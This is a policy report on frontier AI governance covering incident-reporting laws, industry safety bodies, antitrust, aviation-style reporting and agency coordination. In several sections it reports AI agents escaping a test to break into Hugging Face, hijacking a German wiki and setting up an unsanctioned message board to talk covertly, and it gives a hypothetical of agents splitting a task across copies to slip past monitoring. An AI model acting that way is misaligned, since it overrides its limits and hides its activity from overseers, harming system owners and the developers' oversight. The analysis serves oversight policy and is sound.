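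Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. The body would then be deciding how fast the whole industry develops AI, as well as whether individual models are safe. A slowdown could be justified, and competitors may need someone to organise it. But it would affect national security and the economy so widely that an elected government should have to authorise it, rather than a board partly chosen by the companies.

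Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has the opposite concern, according to Kahn. Bengio understands the pragmatic case for voluntary tests but wants a precise plan for making them compulsory, because the least careful developer has the most reason to avoid them. One way to address both concerns is to make membership, examinations and access to models compulsory from the start, but let developers decide whether to release their models. A public agency could hold a narrower power to stop a model on grounds set out in law. The industry body would then work more like INPO, with the agency in the NRC's role.

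Developers should also stay liable for harm caused by a model that passes the body's test. American courts generally protect FINRA from lawsuits over its regulatory work, and an AI body would probably seek the same protection. If passing the test also shielded the developer, someone harmed by the model might have nobody to sue. Bessent told Congress that developers should get no liability exemption. Keeping them liable is more important with an industry body, because the companies would have helped to write the test.

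## Reporting incidents and sharing safety information

Tests and audits find the problems that people look for. Developers discover other dangers by accident, when an engineer notices a model doing something strange during ordinary work. At that point one company knows about the danger, but its rivals, the government and the possible victims don't.

Suppose an engineer finds that a company's AI agents can get past its monitoring software by splitting a forbidden task among several copies of themselves. The company improves the software and reports the trick to the lead agency, which warns other developers and anyone whose systems the agents may have reached. The agency's testers then add the trick to their evaluations, and the results from other companies' models show whether the first company's fix works elsewhere.

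In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes a clearinghouse of this kind for models that developers use internally. A government coordinator would sort reports by severity and pass them to standing groups for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would have a plan ready, such as cutting a model off from the network. A central coordinator could help because a jailbreak that works on one developer's agent may work on similar agents elsewhere before any company's own review catches it. Mehta would give the job to CAISI and the Commerce Department's export control bureau, but acknowledges that neither has a mandate to collect compulsory incident reports.

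### What developers must report, and how fast

California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the bar for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
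- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

This definition is narrow, and only its last category covers near misses. If a foreign spy copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would have no duty under this provision to tell California until somebody got hurt.

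New York copied California's definition of an incident but not its deadline, which gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul proposed the same deadline and legislators negotiated it down to 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72 hours also start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A California developer can spend weeks deciding whether something was an incident before its 15 days begin. New York will probably get more reports that turn out to be wrong, but developers can amend them.

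The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice by Samwald and colleagues turns this into deadlines that depend on the harm.

| | California | New York (from January 2027) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
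| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or having good reason to believe so | Learning that the model was involved |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| If lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | No separate deadline |
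| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |

Under the Code, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* criticizes the Code for leaving the criteria for a reportable incident open. The Commission has since published a template for the reports, and according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

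California and New York both keep the reports out of public records. Officials can share them with other government bodies and must publish an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Neither law requires anyone to warn other developers. If one company reports a trick that works on every company's agents, the others could therefore remain exposed for months.

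### Regular reports on automated research

Some changes are worth reporting before anything goes wrong. California already requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally to the state, normally every three months, and New York will do the same from January 2027. ARI would add federal filings on the automation of AI research, modelled on the reports that listed companies send to the SEC. Developers would file every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change.

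The filings would rely mainly on figures that an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power that AI systems use for autonomous research and the share of their output that people review. Companies' own estimates of how many researchers' work the systems replace would only supplement these figures. Suppose AI agents make 10,000 changes to a developer's code each week and staff review 500 of them, or 5 per cent. If the agents' output quadruples and staff still review only 500 changes, the rate falls to 1.25 per cent. The regulator would see this decline in human oversight even if every change so far had been harmless.

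A company could keep its review rate up by having tired staff click "approve". ARI anticipates this by asking whether supervisors have enough time and information to judge the work, and whether they can and do step in before anyone uses the work. The answers are harder to check than a percentage, so examiners would have to watch or redo some reviews.

The filings would stay confidential, apart from public summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight. The regulator could punish a developer for knowingly false statements, but not just for making a truthful disclosure. ARI would leave the measurement rules to the regulator, which would also need to define a "material change". Without a definition, one developer might file every week while another waits for the next quarter.

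### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was the year's main test of how information about incidents and safety is shared.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
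| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this and pledges to support a joint investigation |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff give more details at a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports |

OpenAI disclosed the attack just one day after discovering it, based on the discovery date in its technical report and the disclosure reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). But it didn't discover the attack until a week after it ended, and by then the victim had already gone public.

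If all three sets of rules had applied, OpenAI's report would have been due on 23 July in New York, 25 July in the EU and 4 August in California. Its public statement came before all three dates. A shorter deadline would have achieved nothing here, because the reporting period starts only when the company learns of the incident. Better monitoring of the agents would have helped much more.

The breach may also have fallen outside all of the rules. No evidence suggests that anyone was injured or that losses came near $1 billion, so only the deception category in California's definition could apply. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI hadn't sanctioned. California could argue that this subverted OpenAI's controls. OpenAI could reply that the agents didn't deceive it, or that the behaviour didn't materially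 raise the risk of catastrophe.

Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the EU's AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market and links the duty to report incidents to market access. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but legislators wrote that limit with planned trials in mind, not an escape from a closed test.

A better trigger would cover any case in which a model gains unauthorised access to a system outside the developer's control, even if the model is not on sale and nobody is hurt. Most such cases would be minor, so the first notice could be a single page.

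### A German wiki and Australia's Medicare portal

OpenAI has filed at least one incident report with the European Commission, about a dormant German wiki that the company's agents took over in spring 2026 and used to message each other. The press reported the filing in early September, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Commission spokesperson would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as the Act requires. The Commission could publish the dates of discovery and filing without revealing anything sensitive.

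The delay may have mattered because agents in both the wiki and the Hugging Face incidents found an unapproved place to exchange messages. If OpenAI understood the first incident before July, promptly warning other developers and outside evaluators could have led them to check their own tests for hidden message boards.

OpenAI was also late in notifying the Australian government about an incident involving the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government needed the information because it owned the affected system. The Californian, New York and EU rules all require developers to report to a regulator, or to an authority such as the police when lives are at risk, but none requires them to tell the system's owner. An American regulator that receives a report might not pass it to a foreign government in time.

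European privacy law separates these two duties. A company that suffers a serious data breach must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours, and must also tell the people affected if the breach puts them at high risk. AI developers could have a similar duty to warn the owner of any system their models have entered. A list of times, accounts and network addresses would be enough for the owner to start changing passwords and checking records, and the developer could send a full explanation later.

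### Why companies hold back

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most detailed scheme for sharing safety information among developers. It sorts information by who should see it. Governments would learn how developers build and use their models, including details of current and upcoming training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks, harms and safeguards, including near misses, which the state laws mostly leave out.

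For example, a developer would tell its rivals that criminals had used malicious software written by its model, but would tell only the government which data centres it had used to train the model. A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own. To make its promise to contribute credible, each developer could pay a deposit and get it back in stages as it took part in good faith.

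Kolt and colleagues still expect companies to hesitate to report, partly because a report could become evidence in a lawsuit. A duty to report bad test results could also lead a developer to test less thoroughly. The paper suggests a safe harbour to protect developers from liability arising from their reports. This needs tight limits, or a company could escape a claim by reporting the harm that caused it. One solution would be to keep the report out of court but let victims prove the same facts from the company's records. Minimum testing requirements would address the incentive to test less.

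Companies also fear for their reputations. A developer that reports ten faults may look worse than one that reports none, although it may have looked harder. Removing the company's name helps, but Kolt and colleagues accept that readers may guess it from the details, especially with so few frontier developers. They therefore propose giving the government the named version and anonymising only the copies for other recipients. The agency could also hold several similar reports and release them together, unless the danger is urgent.

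Developers also worry about rivals, because an incident report can reveal what a new model can do months before its launch. Under Kolt and colleagues' scheme, a report to other developers would describe the dangerous behaviour but leave out the model's design, data and training methods. A company may still refuse to take part unless it knows its competitors will. Receiving other developers' reports in return gives it some reason to join, but a developer that thinks it has little to learn from them can stay out. Compulsory reporting secures participation more reliably.

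### Where antitrust law gets in the way

American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing a description of a jailbreak carries little legal risk, because it doesn't help companies fix prices or limit what they sell. Exchanging launch dates is riskier, and agreeing that nobody will release a model until everyone has fixed a particular fault is riskier still, because it restricts supply.

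Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this, holding that companies can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers would be making much the same argument if they agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous.

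Developers can avoid most of the antitrust problem by reporting incidents to a neutral agency. If the agency then sends out a warning, each company can decide alone what to do about it, and the developers never have to agree on anything. Congress could also exempt direct exchanges between developers from antitrust claims, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. An exemption for AI should exclude prices, customers and release plans, because companies could otherwise present a shared launch schedule as a safety measure. A joint pause would need separate approval from the government.

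### How pilots report their mistakes

Aviation solved a similar problem after an accident that a shared warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance for the approach allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

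The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power over pilots, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976.

A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes or sees a mistake sends NASA a report with a name and telephone number. Experienced pilots and controllers read it and may call for details. NASA then returns the part of the form with the name on it and removes anything else that could identify the person. If the report describes an urgent hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. The rest go into a public database, and NASA publishes selected lessons in a monthly newsletter.

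People who report also get limited protection. The FAA can't use their reports for enforcement. If it learns of a violation some other way, it waives the penalty as long as the violation was accidental and the person reported it to NASA within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. Reports of crimes and accidents aren't protected, and NASA passes them on with the names attached.

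NASA has received more than two million reports through its aviation safety reporting system and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. People in aviation evidently trust the system. Its effect on safety is hard to measure because flying became safer for many reasons, and nobody knows how safe American aviation would have been without it. The number of reports also doesn't show how common a hazard is, since people choose what to report.

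An AI version of the aviation reporting system would probably work best for individual employees, because a handful of companies can't stay anonymous for long but they employ thousands of engineers. Pilots report partly to protect their licences, whereas AI engineers mainly fear being fired. The equivalent of the FAA's waiver would therefore be a ban on employers punishing anyone who reports, enforced by an agency. SB 53 already provides for confidential reports by some employees.

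CAISI has the expertise to understand voluntary reports, and could collect them as long as it has no power to punish developers. If Congress gave it the power to block models, developers and their staff might become reluctant to report to it, as pilots were with the FAA in 1975. Another body would then have to collect the voluntary reports. Compulsory reports of serious incidents should still go to the regulator, just as airlines can't report an accident only to NASA.

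### Planning the response in advance

A warning does little good if the people who receive it don't know what to do. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety frameworks concentrate on prevention and largely neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Everyone benefits from preparation, but the company that slows down or keeps staff on standby bears the burden, so companies prepare too little.

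Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself onto outside computers but can't improve itself further. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would compare the plans, which might show that a developer expects cloud providers to find and delete the copies, while the providers plan to wait for the developer to tell them where to look.

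Public health and nuclear safety already have systems for reporting or classifying incidents. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must tell the World Health Organization about a potential international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The International Atomic Energy Agency helped create a common scale for nuclear incidents, so officials in different countries don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. AI has no equivalent, and its incidents are harder to classify because one incident can fall into several categories. For example, a cyberattack can also disable a biology laboratory's safety systems.

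Companies with good plans might get access to public computing power or government contracts, and could forfeit a bond if they didn't act when a trigger set in their own plan occurred. The bond would encourage vague promises, as SB 53's fines do, so the registry would need to reject plans that don't name specific actions. Mengesha also warns that companies may file plans they can't carry out. Regular exercises, such as ringing the named duty officer at three in the morning, would expose some of these.

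### What a public investigator would have added

The public got three useful reports within about six weeks of the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI wrote one and controlled the evidence for the other two, and the outside researchers had only six days on site. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) also records a government investigation. In that kind of investigation, investigators usually try to determine whether someone broke the law, which gives witnesses a reason to say as little as possible.

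The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to establish their probable cause and recommend changes, but it can't punish anyone or write rules. It can compel witnesses to testify and companies to hand over records. Manufacturers and airlines lend it technical experts, who work under its direction, but it doesn't accept their lawyers or insurers in that role. Courts can't admit its conclusions in lawsuits for damages, although people can still sue using other evidence.

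An investigator with these powers could have examined Hugging Face's records as well as OpenAI's, and chosen which OpenAI staff to interview. It could also have looked into why the agents broke in, which is disputed. Küsters says they did so to get the solutions to a benchmark, whereas METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. The answer affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions better might prevent an attack aimed at getting them but not one aimed at understanding the scoring.

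The NTSB also examines the regulator. After the Dulles crash, it looked at the FAA's procedures as well as the crew's decisions. An investigator of AI incidents could have asked why no public body knew about the agents' earlier behaviour, which was outside the scope of a report on OpenAI's systems. The Transportation Department must respond to the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days, and the NTSB keeps a public record of which ones the department has accepted. Nobody has a comparable duty to respond to recommendations from METR or Redwood.

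NTSB investigations often take more than a year, and in that time an AI developer may replace its model several times. The NTSB partly makes up for the delay by publishing a preliminary report, usually within about 30 days, and making urgent recommendations before the investigation ends. Someone investigating an AI incident would need to do the same, and to secure the agents' logs and an exact copy of the model in the first few days.

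The United States has tried a weaker version for computer security. In 2022 the Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of government officials and industry experts. In 2024 the board published a report on how Chinese hackers had got into Microsoft's email systems, which blamed a series of avoidable errors by the company. But the board had no power to demand evidence, and no statute protected it. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating another Chinese hacking operation, against American telephone companies.

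## Dividing the work among public bodies

If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, at least four American public bodies would have a role in the response. CAISI could test the model, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could help the hospital, the FDA would look at the medical devices on the network, and the FBI could investigate. A lead agency can't have all the expertise and legal authority that AI safety needs, so it spends much of its time getting other agencies to do their part.

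### How one agency can influence another

Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi give the standard legal account in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012). They argue that Congress often gives several agencies power over the same problem, and that merging the agencies is politically difficult and can destroy useful expertise. They therefore compare coordination tools that leave each agency's powers unchanged.

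The lightest form of coordination is consultation, in which one agency asks for another's view before it acts. This works best when the law requires it and makes the agency explain any disagreement. Under the Endangered Species Act, for instance, a federal agency must consult government wildlife experts before approving a dam that could harm a protected species. The experts have no formal veto, but agencies rarely ignore them because a court would expect an explanation. An AI law could likewise require the FDA to consult CAISI about the model inside a diagnostic product, and to give reasons if it rejects CAISI's advice.

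Agencies can also sign agreements on who does what and which information they share. These are quick to write, but courts generally can't enforce them, and agencies seldom check whether the agreements work. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found 71 agreements between federal agencies on food safety. The agencies tracked them poorly and did not fully carry out some. The FDA and the Agriculture Department still both inspected about 1,450 food plants.

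Joint rules take more effort, because both agencies need legal authority and have to agree on the whole text, but they give companies one consistent set of demands. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the road safety agency issued matching standards for greenhouse gases and fuel economy. California agreed to treat cars that met the EPA's standard as meeting its own, so carmakers could design one fleet for the whole country. Freeman helped negotiate this deal in the White House, and she and Rossi acknowledge that it owed much to presidential pressure. Without that pressure, the two agencies might never have finished.

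Presidents can also direct agencies through orders, task forces and "czars". This is the fastest tool, but it can't give an agency powers that Congress withheld, and it may stop working when the president loses interest. CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce is already a modest example of shared staff and laboratories.

Freeman and Rossi rely on case studies, which are good evidence of how each tool works but much weaker evidence of how often it succeeds.

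### Who does what in Washington

| Body | What it contributes | What it can require of a developer |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Model tests and measurement methods | Nothing; developers take part by agreement |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Classified cyber tests, which decide whether the June executive order covers a model | Nothing under the order |
| Energy Department and its national laboratories | Nuclear weapons expertise, supercomputers, secure facilities | Nothing specific to frontier models |
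| CISA | Warnings and help for companies that run infrastructure | Little; it mostly gives advice |
| Commerce Department's export control bureau | Control over who abroad receives sensitive technology | A licence for some exports |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Investigations of unfair or deceptive business practices | Documents and testimony; it can also sue |
| Sector regulators, such as the FDA and bank supervisors | Knowledge of how hospitals and banks use AI | Approval or controls for particular uses |

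The public bodies that know most about dangerous models have the least power to impose requirements on developers, so they need to work with bodies that have legal power but mostly lack the expertise to judge a frontier model. For example, if CAISI finds that a company's public claims about its safeguards are false, it can't punish the company, but the FTC might be able to.

Congress has not put any of these bodies in charge of the others on AI, and presidential documents are inconsistent about which should lead. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, is addressed to 15 officials, including the energy secretary and the heads of the FBI and CIA, but not the commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI. That doesn't stop CAISI from working with security agencies, but it gives those agencies little reason to treat CAISI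 as their lead.

Computing power is also spread across public bodies. Under the Genesis Mission, an executive order of November 2025, the Energy Department combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud systems and federal data into one platform for science and security, according to Fudan University. CAISI could test models there without building its own classified data centre, if the Energy Department gives it time on the machines.

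OpenAI's June blueprint proposes that policymakers order the national security and scientific agencies to provide CAISI with staff and data immediately. Khan thinks this underestimates the difficulty. The clearances and data-sharing arrangements that CAISI's tests need do not exist in usable form, and she suspects that passing intelligence to the testers may be much harder than gathering it. A bioweapons expert at one agency may have information that a CAISI tester needs but no lawful way to share it. A statute would therefore have to set rules for sharing classified information as well as name a lead agency.

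### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* profiles the three officials who lead it with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

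Trump did not say what powers the force would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* points out. He had issued two executive orders on 29 September, one to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in official documents, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) mentions only an announcement for the force. Press reports made its charter public. Without a statute, the force can't order a developer to do anything as a body and depends on powers its members already hold. Ferguson's commission can investigate a company, and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

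The Super Intelligence Force's task is mainly to make recommendations. Its charter covers risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The charter also covers whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* adds that the force may consider automated alerts.

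The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted the charter. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the meeting started the force's 120-day term, which would put the deadline at 12 February 2027. The members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and infrastructure, on biosecurity, and on control of and accountability for models. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that they did not discuss new laws or rules.

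Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches and jailbreaks. That week, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the force's leaders told developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the six corporate signatories of the White House accord on 3 December and set dates for hiring auditors, adopting internal controls and convening board committees.

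This is a fair amount of work for two months, and a single group that can call in the Pentagon, the FTC and the developers is an improvement on June, when companies didn't know which office was in charge. But the force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and a legal duty to report incidents would require an act of Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. UA.News, citing Politico, reports that the White House did not tell several influential Republican senators about the plan before announcing it. Clayton has said that the force will explore what Congress could do, so it will need those senators' support.

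### Europe's split between models and uses

Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most of the AI systems built with them. Spain created a specialised AI agency for its share of this work, while Ireland gave its share to 15 existing authorities.

A small German firm might build a tool for ranking emergency patients on top of an American developer's model. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, a German authority will check the tool. If the tool ranks patients wrongly because of a fault in the model, the authority may need information that only the developer has. It can then ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever information it considers relevant. When one company makes both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office generally supervises both.

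The AI Board tries to keep the national authorities consistent through advice and recommendations, but it can't overrule them. The Act assigns responsibility much more clearly than American law does. The weak point is the AI Office's small staff. If 20 national authorities send it difficult requests in the same month, the people who are supposed to supervise the models will have to handle those too.

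### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

In a 2023 white paper, the British government chose to rely on existing regulators rather than create one for AI. It asked them to apply five general principles, such as safety and fairness, within their own fields. For example, the medicines regulator looks at diagnostic software, and the Information Commissioner looks at the use of personal data. UK AISI can give these regulators technical help but can't direct them, and they can't use its tests as a legal condition for releasing a frontier model.

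Leaving AI oversight to sector regulators makes good use of what they know about hospitals or banks. It works badly for dangers a model poses before anyone has put it to a particular use. If a new model could help amateurs attack power stations, UK AISI could discover this, but no UK regulator has a general power to stop the developer from releasing it.

A dispute over Grok, xAI's chatbot, exposed a similar gap. In January 2026 the communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into the social network X after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people. The Information Commissioner then opened one into the use of personal data. But Ofcom said it could not investigate images made with the separate Grok app because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. Its power to investigate an image therefore depended on whether someone had made it on X or in the app, even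 though the same model could produce it in both.

Four British regulators, including Ofcom and the Information Commissioner, share research and advice through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The forum can identify gaps in the regulators' legal powers, but only Parliament can fill them.

### Federal law and the states

Most of the binding US rules on frontier safety come from the states, and the federal government has tried to remove some of them without first replacing them. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, until the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order itself does not override any of them.

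OpenAI calls its alternative "reverse federalism". States would try out rules first, and Congress would build on what the laws in California, New York and Illinois have in common. Federal law would then override state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks". States could still regulate areas such as child protection, electricity and AI education. Developers would have one set of duties instead of several, and Congress would begin with rules that companies already know.

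Khan mainly criticizes the timing. Congress can override state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop the evaluation methods and certify the assessors that OpenAI's plan relies on. If Congress overrode the state laws first, developers would have neither working state rules nor a working federal system. She also expects long court fights over which state laws concern "the same" risks. The state laws, the EU's Code and CAISI's agreements use different definitions, thresholds and reporting formats, so Congress has no settled consensus to adopt.

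Mortgage lending offers some evidence about such a gap. In 2004 the federal supervisor of national banks exempted them from state laws against predatory lending. *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019) compared national banks in states that had such laws with national banks in states that didn't. The newly exempt banks made more loans with penalties for early repayment, which many of the state laws had restricted, and their local competitors responded with other kinds of risky loans. In 2010 Congress narrowed the exemption and created a federal consumer finance agency.

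The banks clearly stood to profit from what the states had restricted. State AI laws mostly require developers to publish plans and report incidents, so developers would gain less from having those laws overridden and might well keep publishing. The competitors' response is more worrying for AI, because if one developer dropped a costly precaution after an override, its rivals would have a reason to drop theirs.

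Under ARI's blueprint, complying with federal law would satisfy a state duty only if the state duty were equivalent or weaker. If federal law required a report within 48 hours, one federal report would also satisfy New York's 72-hour rule. If a state required two audits a year and federal law required only one, the developer would still owe the state the second audit.

This avoids the gap, because no state duty disappears until a federal duty of at least equal strength exists. It gives developers less certainty than OpenAI's plan, since any state could add something stricter. Someone would also have to decide which of two different duties is stronger, which isn't obvious when one requires a short notice within 72 hours and the other a detailed account within five days. The federal regulator could publish a list of state duties it considers satisfied, subject to appeal, so that companies wouldn't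 have to guess.

Congress could also combine the two ideas and let federal law replace state law one subject at a time, after an official certifies that the federal rules on that subject work. Rules on publishing safety frameworks could be among the first to switch, because Khan considers publication the easiest part to set up. Federal law could not replace state law on audits until there are accredited auditors.

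In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan released a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Legislators release discussion drafts to get comments before introducing a bill, and the act was still at that stage when Khan wrote on 18 June. In October, Crowell & Moring wrote that Congress was considering another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which covers risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation.

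### Tests that several countries can use

Frontier developers sell the same models in many countries, so each government has a reason to test them. The national institutes agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to cooperate, and their network first met in San Francisco that November. Britain now coordinates the network, which has since dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

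The network's main products are joint tests. In the first, several institutes ran the same tests on Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 model and found that small differences in method could change the results. In the second, they tested two open models in ten languages and found safeguards often worked somewhat less well outside English. A third, in 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

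Through these exercises, the institutes have learned to test models consistently, which they must do before one country can rely on another's results. But the first two exercises used models that anyone could already download, so they are poor evidence that governments would share findings about an unreleased model. In September, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI, which suggests that governments might not share such findings.

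Chemical regulation offers a model for sharing test results. Under a 1981 agreement, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, accept each other's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed common methods and passes inspections. Each government still decides whether to allow the chemical. The OECD estimates that this saves governments and companies about €309 million a year. AI institutes could similarly accept each other's test results but decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough.

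Aviation authorities go further and rely heavily on each other's certificates, which works only while they trust each other's checks. After the 737 MAX crashes, Europe's aviation regulator did its own review of the aircraft and cleared it about two months after the FAA did. An AI agreement should likewise allow a regulator to do its own review.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes turning the network into an international agency in stages. The network would start with joint evaluations, then agree on safeguards, monitor whether countries apply them and eventually inspect data centres. Only countries with certified regulation could import the most advanced AI chips. This would give governments a strong reason to join, but it depends on the United States and its allies controlling the chips and agreeing to share authority. Two years later,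 the network is still at the joint evaluation stage.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how well prepared 24 countries were, using public information up to the end of August. Most had set up institutions, but fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and exchange across borders was particularly lacking. Employees of Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, contributed to the report, which was written for the World Internet Conference, and its reliance on public information means it may have missed confidential cooperation. Its main recommendation is still sensible: governments should first make their evaluations comparable, so that one country can review another's evidence.

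### Duplicate demands, gaps and turf disputes

Cybersecurity shows how far duplication can go when each agency acts reasonably on its own. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. A company could have to file different forms by different deadlines while its staff were still trying to stop the attacker.

AI developers could soon face something similar. One incident might require reports to California, New York and the AI Office, as well as to Michael's planned system. A lead agency could design a single form that asks for the facts every authority needs, and pass the completed form to the others. Each authority could still ask follow-up questions, but the engineers would write the basic account only once.

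Turf disputes can do more damage than duplication because they can leave a danger with no agency supervising it. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked whether it should regulate privately traded derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a bond. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC publicly opposed her, arguing that her inquiry would cast doubt on existing contracts and questioning her agency's authority. Congress froze the commission's work on the subject, then in 2000 exempted most of these contracts from regulation.

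The insurer AIG later used such contracts to sell vast amounts of protection against defaults on mortgage bonds. Its federal supervisor, a small agency for savings banks, failed to see the danger. The government eventually committed about $182 billion to rescue the company. Born's agency might not have prevented this, but it would have been monitoring the market in which AIG sold the protection.

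The AI equivalent would be a danger not covered by the NSA's cyber tests, the FDA's regulation of products or CAISI's voluntary agreements. One example might be a model that manipulates its users without hacking anything. The lead agency could keep a public list of severe risks and the body responsible for each, which would quickly reveal any risk that had not been assigned.

### A council that can't give orders

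Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010 to find the kind of risk that regulators had missed at AIG. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its ten voting members include the heads of the main financial regulators. The council can place a large nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if two-thirds of the voting members, including the chair, agree.

The council used this power on four companies, including the insurers AIG and MetLife. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge overturned the decision because the council had not assessed how likely the company was to fall into financial distress or what supervision would cost it. The Trump administration dropped the appeal, and by October 2018 the council had released the other three.

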